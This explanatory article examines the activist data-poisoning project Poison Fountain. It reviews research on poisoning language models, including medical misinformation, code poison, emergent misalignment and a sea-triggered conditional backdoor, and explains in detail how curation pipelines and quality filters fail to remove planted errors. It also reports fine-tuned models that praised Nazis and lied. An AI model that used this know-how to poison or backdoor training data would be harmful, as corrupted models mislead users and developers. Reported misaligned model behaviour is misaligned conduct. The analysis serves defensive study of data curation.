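| Share of junk in the posts | Science questions (popular posts) | Long-text tasks (popular posts) | Science questions (low-quality posts) | Long-text tasks (low-quality posts) |
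|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

People who cite this study usually quote the bottom row, which shows a large fall from 72.1 to 57.2 after extra training on nothing but junk. At 20% junk, the score hardly changed. With the low-quality posts, which seem closer to misinformation, there was little or no decline even at 80%.

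Training on the control posts also hurt the model. It scored 77.2 on the science questions before any of this training, so about five points of the drop with popular junk came from training on tweets of any kind. The popular posts were also much shorter than the controls, which may explain part of the decline on long texts. However, Xing and colleagues found that popularity predicted the overall effect better than length did.

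The experiment used only about 1.2 million tokens of each kind of post, so a small amount of text can damage a finished model if it is then trained on that text alone. A developer would have to choose to do this. Poisoned pages in a pretraining set, by contrast, are mixed with trillions of other tokens.

Model collapse, which supporters of Poison Fountain have also cited, happens under different conditions. A rare fact may be missing from one model's output by chance, so the next model, trained on that output, can't learn or reproduce it. These losses accumulate, and the text becomes narrower with each generation. This can happen even if none of the text is wrong, but only if machine-written text displaces the original human writing, since otherwise the rare facts would keep coming back.

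### Medical misinformation and faulty code

The experiment that best supports the claim about small quantities is by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They started with the Pile, a widely used public training set. They chose 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and found that about 4.5% of the documents mentioned at least one of the 60. According to TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with it, one field at a time.

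Models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers about the targeted field and about medical subjects the researchers had not altered. When the team lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model, but NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, calls the increase in the risk of harm significant.

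The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The articles would total 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data, at about 500 tokens each.

The false text made up far more than 0.001% of the text on its subject, which is the effect of ε in the calculation. If it had been spread evenly over all 60 topics, it would have made up roughly 0.001 / 4.5, or one part in 4,500, of the text about them. If it had all concerned one average topic, it would have made up about one part in 75 of the text on that topic.

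Still, one in 75 is only 1.3%, so frequency alone can't explain 7% wrong answers. Either an unpoisoned model of this kind makes many medical mistakes anyway, or these models generalised from the false articles more than an ideal model would. The spread to other medical subjects suggests at least some generalisation. This is the best evidence from pretraining in the activists' favour.

However, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The researchers present this as a warning that standard tests can miss dangerous errors, which seems right. It also means that a model can give more harmful advice without getting worse in general. The false articles targeted medicine, whereas Poison Fountain's output covers subjects ranging from satellite programs to baseball, so the same number of pages would make up a smaller share of the text on each subject.

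Alber and colleagues tried to repair the models with better prompts and with further training on instructions, but neither helped much. They had more success with a program that compared medical statements in the models' answers with a database of established relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

*Train in Vain* (2026) describes poison meant to stop people from training on a code collection without permission. When this poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, models solved clearly fewer programming problems than models fine-tuned on clean data, and the gap grew at 50% and 100%. For StarCoderBase, an open coding model, 1% poison canceled most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

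This is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because fine-tuning on the poisoned data left StarCoderBase at roughly the level it had before. The model failed to improve rather than losing skills it already had. The researchers had also designed the poison to interfere with learning, and the altered programs still worked, whereas Poison Fountain serves code that looks normal and often doesn't work. The researchers also tried several older kinds of poison, most of which had little effect unless all of the data was poisoned. In some tests, models trained on these older poisons even beat the one trained on clean data.

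Poison with a narrower aim seems to have little effect on general ability, in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data of 12 models to change their answers on particular tasks, then gave the models three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across the 36 comparisons, scores changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point, and 16 scores rose.

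### Emergent misalignment

The activists' strongest argument comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in answer to factual questions. It needed no trigger to do this, and the training data contained no examples of such behavior. If narrow faults in code can change a model this broadly, one can't dismiss Poison Fountain just because each of its mistakes is rare.

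Other kinds of bad data besides insecure code do this too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about eight subjects, including health, car maintenance, mathematics and science. All eight sets made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones. Such training data is quite close to what Poison Fountain produces.

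The OpenAI researchers also found a likely mechanism. They identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to kinds of characters, and one of these, which they call a toxic persona, became more active after the bad training. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original model made it give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. Pretraining text contains many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers appears to make the model act more like the characters who would give such answers, in other ways as well.

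However, the effect needed a large share of bad data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were wrong health advice, or 75% were insecure code. They don't regard these figures as safe limits, because earlier research had poisoned models with much smaller shares of bad data. In their tests, the toxic persona was already more active at 5%, when the model's behaviour still seemed normal.

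A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some misalignment remained when only a small share of the data was insecure code, but the usual questions didn't reveal it. The study trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when the questions asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. In that format, it was still 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code, and some misalignment remained when only 5% was.

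They found the same pattern with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The resulting model showed no misalignment when asked about making money quickly, but when asked about doing so in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions did not fall. Dilution had turned a general fault into something like a backdoor triggered by the sea, as expected from the mixture calculation, because ε is still high in contexts that resemble the bad examples.

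Dilution doesn't always work so well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical and sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. The subject of the bad advice mattered far more than the mixing. Perhaps bad advice resembles ordinary conversation more than insecure code does, so the model has fewer cues for telling the two apart.

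It is also unclear how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, which matters because the leading models are much larger than the open models tested. The effect appeared late, after the model had almost finished learning the task, and stopping training early often avoided it.

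Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse the misalignment. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that such quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. They also reproduced emergent misalignment and found it very sensitive to superficial features of the dataset.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fine-tuning, which differs from pretraining in more than the amount of data. The bad examples in these experiments were an assistant's answers to a user, so they directly taught the model how the assistant behaves. They also came at the end of training, when little or nothing followed to correct them. A faulty web page comes much earlier, among billions of documents by all sorts of writers. The model can learn that such pages exist, but the assistant that developers later build from it need not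 write like them.

Still, pretraining text has some influence on the finished assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the mix of text about AI in pretraining affected how often models behaved badly by default. But fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad advice outweighed these differences. The researchers fine-tuned four models with different pretraining this way, and all four became misaligned, including those that had behaved best before.

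Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad examples diluted among other text in real pretraining might also cause conditional misalignment. For Poison Fountain, the conditions would be whatever distinguishes its pages from other text. If the pages have a recognisable style, most of the harm should appear only in contexts that share it, which few users would encounter by accident. If they look just like ordinary code, the harm would not be confined this way, but the model would also learn from all the correct code on the web, which should weaken their effect.

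## What do developers do to scraped text before training on it?

Developers discard most of the text that crawlers collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest public accounts of how they do it. The team reduced 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl to 9.7 billion before it began selecting them by quality.

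| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 |
| After simple rules and an English-language filter | 38.7 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |

For example, a web tutorial on how large the Earth looks from a satellite might be written in clear English but give the same wrong figure for the Earth's radius as the Poison Fountain sample. The error would make almost no difference to how developers process the page.

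### Crawling and text extraction

A crawler first has to collect the tutorial. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that crawlers should leave alone. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes that owners can also limit how many requests one internet address may make, and that legal agreements keep some sites out of crawls altogether. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than a million customers of the web-services company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. These measures protect the owners' work and bandwidth, but they may slightly raise the share of poison in the scraped text, because publishers who block crawlers withdraw good text, while Poison Fountain's participants want crawlers to visit.

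Crawlers also need a limit on how many pages they take from one site, since some sites generate endless pages. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into Iocaine, a tarpit, and into an ordinary site with similar page sizes and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. When they stopped it in the tarpit after 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. The limit is meant to save the crawler's time, but it also restricts how much poison any one website can deliver, however much the feed can generate.

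Olmo 3's web pages come from crawls that ended in December 2024, so they can't include anything from Poison Fountain, which appeared a year later. The models came out in late 2025, so at that pace a page takes about a year to get from the web into a finished model.

Blocklists of web addresses, meant to catch spam and adult sites, then removed about 1% of the documents.

A crawled page is a file of HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay the page out. Extraction software pulls out the readable text and is meant to leave out menus and other clutter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared two such programs with the plain text that Common Crawl itself supplies. Models trained on the programs' output averaged about 24 across 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and those trained on Common Crawl's text averaged about 21. Good extraction therefore helps developers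 a lot, but it keeps any errors in the readable text, such as the tutorial's wrong radius.

### Rules about the shape of a text

Developers then use simple rules to remove spam, fragments and pages that aren't really prose. In Olmo 3, limits on length removed 40% of the original documents. Another 22% had too many symbols or too few letters, and 12.5% were too repetitive. A small classifier that recognises languages removed 2.4% as non-English.

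Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they chose such rules for FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens. They compared a better and a worse collection of web pages on more than 50 properties. For the properties that differed, they trained small models to find out which cut-offs raised benchmark scores. One resulting rule discards a page if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters, as in a menu or a list of links. Another, which removed about 12% of tokens, discards pages in which repeated lines make up too much of the text.

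FineWeb also uses a rule from an older dataset, C4, that drops every page containing a curly bracket. This keeps out code, because many programming languages use these brackets and ordinary prose hardly ever does. The rule would probably remove many of Poison Fountain's programs. Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb is likely to contain little code, and advise users to add some from elsewhere.

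The whole rule-based stage cost the Olmo team about $11,300 in computing, or less than five cents per million documents. At that price, a program can count characters and search for stock phrases, but it can't check facts such as the Earth's radius.

### How developers find copies

The same article often appears on many websites, and crawlers fetch the same page month after month. Developers remove copies because repeated text wastes computation during training and makes models more likely to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find because software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each text, and identical texts have identical hashes. For Olmo 3, removing exact copies eliminated two thirds of the documents that had passed the rules.

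Near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, require a measure of overlap. Let A and B be the sets of all five-word sequences in two documents. Their Jaccard similarity is

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of sequences that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in at least one. If each document has 1,000 different sequences and they share 857, then s = 857 / 1,143 ≈ 0.75.

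Computing this for every pair of documents would take far too long, since 12.8 billion documents form about 80 billion billion pairs, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The software applies the function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Each sequence in A ∪ B is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two documents' results match exactly when that sequence occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore s.

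A single match could easily be luck, so the software repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b groups of r numbers. It treats two documents as near-copies if all r numbers agree in at least one group. The probability that a given group agrees completely is s^r, and the probability that it doesn't is 1 − s^r. All b groups fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

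FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, 0.75^8 is about 0.10 and 0.90^14 is about 0.23, so the software flags the pair with a probability of about 77%. Penedo and colleagues report the same figure. With the same settings, the probability rises steeply as documents become more alike:

| Similarity | Probability that the software flags the pair |
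|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

The software then keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies. FineWeb's pipeline picks it at random. Olmo 3's pipeline first checks how similar the documents actually are, then keeps the most recently crawled version.

Suppose somebody made the faulty tutorial by copying a correct one of 1,000 words and changing only the radius. If the radius appears once, the change affects at most five of the 996 five-word sequences, so the similarity is about 0.99. The software will almost certainly flag the pair if both versions are in the collection, but it can't identify the correct version, so it may keep the wrong one.

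Newly generated text is much harder to catch. Two independently written tutorials on the same subject may share stock phrases, but few five-word sequences. Even if their similarity were 0.2, the software would flag only about one such pair in 28,000. Poison Fountain generates a new page for each request, and 98% of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique. Deleting exact copies would therefore remove very few of its pages, and MinHash would help only if the generator reused most of its wording from one page to the next.

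Pages that appear repeatedly in web crawls are often better training text than unique pages like these. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they first removed near-copies across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots together, which cut 90% of the text from an old 2013 snapshot. Models trained on the remaining 10% did worse than models trained on the removed text. The remaining text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting, presumably because good pages stay online for years and crawlers keep collecting them. The researchers instead removed near-copies only within each snapshot, which cut FineWeb from about 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. Their remaining rules brought it down to 15 trillion.

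The Olmo team added a third step to remove headers, footers and other boilerplate. It deletes passages of at least 500 bytes that occur in several places. This cut 14% of the remaining text but removed few whole documents.

### What a quality classifier measures

After deduplication, a quality classifier scores the remaining pages. Li and colleagues compared several kinds and got the best results from fastText, a small program that works from individual words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, and the other half were examples of what they wanted, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. Together with the earlier steps, this reduced 240 trillion tokens of raw text to 3.8 trillion.

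The score measures how much a page resembles a helpful explanation, so the tutorial with the wrong radius would score as high as a correct one.

Li and colleagues also tried filtering pages by reputation, using PageRank, Google's method of ranking a page by the links that lead to it. Models trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank averaged 26.1 across 22 tasks, compared with 27.5 without any such filter and 30.2 with fastText. A PageRank filter might have caught poison on obscure websites, but these results give developers little reason to use one.

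Developers now use language models to help decide which pages to keep. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb. They kept the text that scored at least 3, which was 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text answered 57% of the questions correctly on ARC, a test of school science, compared with 46% for models trained on the full FineWeb.

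Llama was instructed to rate pages on relevance to school subjects, coherence and suitability for teaching, but not on correctness. It may have given lower ratings to some pages with errors, but the small classifier makes the final decisions, and it would have had to learn to detect such errors from the ratings alone. Developers could also ask a language model about every page directly. Li and colleagues tried a version of this, in which a model judged whether each page was helpful, and it scored 28.6, lower than fastText, which takes much less compute.

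These pipelines contain no test for truth partly because developers choose filters by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their benchmark scores. The medical misinformation in the *Nature Medicine* study hardly affected benchmark scores, so a filter that removed those false articles would not have visibly raised the scores, and developers would have had no reason to keep it.

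### Mixing the sources

The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each by quality score. It discarded the bottom 40% of every topic and repeated the best pages, up to seven times for the top 5%. This removes poisoned pages with low scores, but a poisoned page that scores very well counts several times towards the poison rate.

The team decided how much of each topic to include by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing the results. The best-performing mixture gave much more weight to science and software development, both of which Poison Fountain imitates.

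The final set had 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% was general web text, 13.6% came from academic PDFs and 6.9% was code from GitHub. Most of the rest was mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The team's own crawler collected the PDFs, mainly from research sites and paper repositories. It obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. Curated sources like these dilute poison from ordinary websites, but they made up only about a fifth of this set.

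Replacing web text with curated sources doesn't always improve a model. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources, models trained on weakly filtered web text improved, but the score of the model trained on their own strictly filtered set fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

### Source code

Most code in training sets comes from public repositories rather than ordinary web pages. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on coding models from the BigCode research project, describes a collection taken from an archive of such repositories. A program that Poison Fountain serves on a web page would not enter this collection unless someone also uploaded it to a repository, as the tool Slopinator does.

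The BigCode team first excluded code with unsuitable licences. It then removed files that had extremely long lines, contained very few letters, or had been generated by other programs. To find near-copies it used MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.7, and from each group it preferred the copy in the repository with the most stars and forks, which are signs of popularity on GitHub. The nearest thing to a security check was a malware scan, which removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Malware scanners look for known malicious programs, so they wouldn't catch a wrong constant in a satellite calculation.

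These steps discarded a lot of text but very little Python. Deduplicated code in 32 popular languages took up about 6.5 terabytes, of which 1.9 terabytes went into training the largest model. More than half of the reduction was in HTML. About 56.2 million of the 56.9 million deduplicated Python files remained.

Some of the smaller sources had been through a kind of human check. The team kept only pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the project had approved or merged. Ordinary source files didn't need approval.

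The obvious way to check a program is to run it. This would catch Poison Fountain's satellite program, which stops with an error. But a program whose only fault was the wrong radius would run normally and print a wrong answer, and nobody would notice without the right answer to compare it with. Many files also can't run without other files or libraries that aren't at hand. The StarCoder 2 report mentions that earlier attempts to compile code taken from repositories often failed.

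For these reasons, developers usually test by execution only where they already know the expected result. The StarCoder 2 data includes more than 200,000 functions in less common languages that had passed unit tests, which compare a function's output with the correct one. *Olmo 3* describes a set of reasoning problems for which a Python program checked each answer, and the team discarded the solutions that failed. This tests correctness, but only on problems that the team generated itself, and those problems supplied only about 0.16% of the text in a later stage of training.

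### Rewriting text with language models

That later stage, midtraining, came between pretraining and post-training and used 100 billion carefully selected tokens. More than half of them were synthetic, meaning language models or other programs had written or rewritten the text. For example, the team turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and had a model rewrite mathematical web pages.

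It treated some Python code in a similar way. The team threw out files with syntax errors and filtered the others with a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it. A language model then improved the style of each file and, in a second pass, the code itself. This step is the most likely to correct the satellite program, since a capable model may recognise a wrong radius or a misplaced minus sign. But the model could also preserve the mistake in tidier code, because rewriting is supposed to keep the meaning. In tests reported in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, rewriting removed unnatural strings of poison but left about two thirds of planted claims intact.

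### What the leading companies disclose

These details all come from open projects. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their curation choices as "closely guarded trade secrets". Li and colleagues found that even the companies behind Llama, Mistral and Gemma, models whose parameters anyone can download, had published at most a coarse description of their training data.

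The documents released with two leading models in 2025 were similarly brief. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 listed public web text, non-public data from third parties, and synthetic data among its sources, and named deduplication and classification as cleaning methods. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentioned filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content. Neither card gave thresholds or the share of text removed, and neither mentioned poisoning. Information about crawling is just as limited. Zhang and colleagues note that operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store, so the researchers had to study Common Crawl instead.

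Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for these summaries doesn't require companies to explain how they filtered the text for quality. It mainly covers where the data came from, including the web domains that a company scraped most heavily.

The leading companies may well do more than the open projects. They have much larger budgets, and their models could recognise many of Poison Fountain's mistakes if somebody paid to run them over enough text. Anthropic helped write the 250-document study, so it knows about the problem. But outsiders can't check what any of these companies do about it, and can test Poison Fountain's output only against pipelines researchers have published.

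## How much of Poison Fountain's output could reach a training set?

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security published the first direct measurements of how much of Poison Fountain's output could reach a training set. They collected a sample of the output, searched Common Crawl for pages that came from the project's feed, and ran the sample through reconstructions of four public curation pipelines. Their results are evidence about two terms in the formula for the poison rate, V × c × k / T: c, the fraction of the served text that crawlers store, and k, the fraction of the stored text that survives curation.

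### What the feed serves

In August 2026 the researchers collected 2,000 responses from the feed. Of these, 1,003 were programs and 968 were text. The researchers left out the other 29, which either mixed the two or couldn't be read by their software. Of 50 text documents they checked for style, 41 looked like technical documentation and seven like news. The programs had a median length of 130 lines, compared with 66 in The Stack, a public collection of source code.

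Three members of the team then read 322 of the documents, looking for false statements of fact, broken logic, calls to library functions that don't exist, and misuse of real library functions. They found at least one defect in 219 documents (68.0%), including 66.5% of the programs and 69.6% of the text documents. Broken logic appeared in 56.7% of the programs and 62.7% of the text documents. In addition, 57.9% of the programs misused a real library function, and 41.8% of the text documents contained an invented fact.

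One program, for example, should save a value if there is one and a blank if there isn't, but it does the reverse. A page of documentation recommends a feature for users of "Python 3.20+", a version of the programming language that does not exist. Other errors are cruder, such as the phrase "serves success, your not your comfort" in an otherwise fluent document.

Three careful readers found no errors in nearly a third of the documents, so a model trained on those would just get more ordinary text. In the published examples, each defective document contains only a few wrong words or symbols. The share of wrong tokens in the feed must therefore be far below 68%, although nobody has measured it.

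The specific mistakes also don't repeat. Every defect the readers confirmed occurred in only one of the 2,000 documents. The material that does recur is genuine, such as real function names, licence notices and the names of real people and organisations. Training on thousands of these pages would expose a model to the correct parts many times and to each error once.

### Can language models find the errors?

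The researchers also gave six language models the instructions that the human readers had used. They compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of documents on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kimi-K2, the model that came closest to the human readers, agreed with them on 80% of the documents. But the readers called 68.0% of the documents defective and the model 59.6%, so two judges guessing at those rates would agree on

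0.680 × 0.596 + 0.320 × 0.404 ≈ 0.53,

or 53% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.57. The lowest score among the six models was 0.16, while the three human readers scored 0.92 with each other on a version of the measure for more than two judges.

Three of the models got the overall defect rate about right, but partly by flagging the wrong documents. They were better at detecting nonexistent functions and false facts, which a reader can check immediately, than broken logic and misused functions, which often require reading the whole document.

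This result is poor for a replacement reader but not necessarily for a filter. Kimi-K2's figures imply that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the others. Developers already discard most of what crawlers collect, and some might accept losing a further fifth of their good pages, though the false alarm rate on ordinary web pages could differ. The greater obstacle is probably the cost of running a capable model over billions of documents. The test doesn't show how well a determined developer could do, because none of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026 and the researchers did not adjust the models' instructions to improve the results.

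### From a terabyte a day to 14 documents

Poison Fountain aims to serve a terabyte of poison a day, or about 250 billion tokens, according to a second-hand source, an April blog post reposted on bubbles.town. At this rate, it would serve as much text in 24 days as Olmo 3's 5.93-trillion-token training set contains. However, a web server sends a page only when a visitor or crawler requests it. If the average page is 5,000 bytes, serving a terabyte a day would take 200 million requests a day. Common Crawl usually stores around two billion pages in a monthly crawl, or roughly 70 million a day. To meet the target, crawlers would have to request Poison Fountain's pages about three times as often as Common Crawl saves pages from the entire web.

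To find out what Common Crawl had kept, Zhang and colleagues gathered 173 possible addresses from Reddit posts and comments. Only eight were ones where someone had publicly said they were serving generated pages. The researchers looked up all eight in Common Crawl's index for the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, then downloaded every stored page to check that it contained a tool's output.

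| Source | Pages stored | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit | 511 | 495 |
| A tarpit that a blogger built | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

In six months, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the feed, or about one page in a billion. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 140,000 tokens, which a server meeting the target would send in about a twentieth of a second. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens in a training set the size of Olmo 3's would take about 59 million tokens, or 59,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each.

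The five addresses with nothing in the archive included the only independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers could check, which Common Crawl had no record of. The reasons varied for the other four. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored them without their content.

Nepenthes did much better because each address in its maze has its own text and links to further addresses, so a crawler keeps finding new pages. Common Crawl held even more from two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. The researchers left those 4,353 distinct documents out of the table because nobody had disclosed the source on Reddit. Crawlers will evidently store a lot of generated material from a single operator. Poison Fountain's feed doesn't appear to restrict crawlers either, since it answers every request with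 generated content, even one for robots.txt. The researchers don't explain why Common Crawl nevertheless took so little from it.

The count of 14 is a minimum. A participating website serves the poison under its own address, so a search of known addresses misses sites whose owners never mention joining. The researchers coded 45 Reddit threads about Poison Fountain, and about 12 contained a claim that somebody had deployed it, but the eight addresses included only one independent site. Searching the archive for the text itself doesn't help, because each error occurs only once and the text that repeats is genuine.

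Common Crawl may also collect less of the poison than the AI companies do. Website owners choose which crawlers to send to the feed, and if an owner diverts only the AI companies' crawlers, Common Crawl gets the normal pages. Those companies don't publish what they collect, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

It is also unclear how many site owners are willing to take part. In atomic128's discussion, one commenter warned that anyone who passes on another server's responses without checking them could end up hosting material that nobody else wants to host. Another predicted that Google would drop participating sites from its search results. Neither offered evidence, but a business that depends on visitors has reason to take both risks seriously.

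### A tarpit page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues also looked for output from these tools in FineWeb, a finished training set whose public release covers Common Crawl's archives up to June 2025. Poison Fountain appeared about six months later, so FineWeb can't contain any of its pages. Nepenthes came out in January 2025, and Common Crawl stored 53 of its pages that year.

Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in two of those crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from the same two crawls and found one Nepenthes page. Nepenthes produces text with a Markov generator, which picks each word according to what followed the preceding words in some sample text. The page includes a passage about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

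The researchers' reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline also predicts about one page, since it kept 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages in Common Crawl, and 3.0% of 36 is 1.08. A single page can't confirm a percentage precisely, but the match is some reason to trust the reconstruction's results for Poison Fountain.

### What the filters removed

The researchers reconstructed four pipelines. Those of FineWeb, the older dataset C4, and Li and colleagues' DCLM handle web text, while StarCoder2's handles source code. As controls, the researchers used unfiltered Common Crawl pages, unfiltered GitHub files, and genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects. The table shows how much of each survived.

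| Material | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% | – |
| Unfiltered web pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% | – |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered GitHub code | – | – | – | 95.0% |

The code passed curation almost as often as real code. Curation barely lowered the share of audited programs that were defective, from 66.5% to 65.2%. Some simple automatic checks would not have helped much either. Nearly all of the code (99.7%) had valid syntax, and only 3.0% of the programs tried to load a library that the researchers' software couldn't find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack. Among Python programs that used the standard library, 3.4% referred to something in it that doesn't exist, compared with 3.8% for real code.

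These results apply only to code in public repositories, and the researchers did not measure how much of Poison Fountain's code people have uploaded there. Ten of the 14 documents in Common Crawl are programs, and all ten passed when the team ran them through the StarCoder2 filters. But they are web pages, so they would normally go through a text pipeline instead, and the study has no survival rates for code in such pipelines.

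None of the pipelines removed any text because it was wrong. The DCLM figure for text reflects a pipeline that keeps very little of anything. It also rejected 99.8% of unfiltered web pages and 98.8% of documents from FineWeb, which had already been through another pipeline. FineWeb's pipeline removed 87% of the poison and 99.7% of the genuine documentation. A single rule about the form of the writing accounted for 97.2% of the losses of Poison Fountain's text, and that rule removed an even larger share of the real documentation.

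A developer can't rely on this kind of accidental protection, because survival depends on a document's format and the project often changes its generator.

The audit supports the same conclusion. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 text documents that the team read closely, and 23 of those 27 (85.2%) were defective, compared with 69.6% of all 158. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the defect rate, but it gives no sign that filtering lowered it.

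The comparison with unfiltered web pages makes the poison look more successful than it was, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English and these pipelines remove other languages. Of the pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survived C4's. Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's filters clearly less often than ordinary English pages did, and C4's about as often.

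Quality classifiers were no better at detecting the poison. Penedo and colleagues' classifier for educational value gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21 on a scale from 0 to 5, slightly higher than the 1.14 it gave FineWeb's text. When the researchers applied DCLM's classifier without the steps that normally come before it, 42.6% of the poison scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. So did 89.7% of the output from Iocaine, which consists of titles, links and strings of words with no article.

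Zhang and colleagues also tested the filters on three published sets of poisoned data that other researchers had used to plant backdoors. In every comparison, the survival rate of the poisoned documents was within 6.4 percentage points of that of the clean originals. The filters therefore have trouble removing poison that has been shown to work, as well as Poison Fountain's output, whose effect nobody has tested.

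The survival rates give a rough estimate of how many of the 14 documents in Common Crawl could reach a training set. Four of them are text. If they are typical of the feed, a developer who filtered those six crawls the way FineWeb does should expect about half a document (4 × 0.13) to get through. C4's filters would let through about two documents, and DCLM's almost certainly none. The leading companies' pipelines could be stricter or more lenient than any of these.

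### Who was right about the filters?

Reddit users disagree about whether filters catch this sort of output, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that each side is partly right. The arguments on Hacker News are easier to compare with the results because people there named particular methods.

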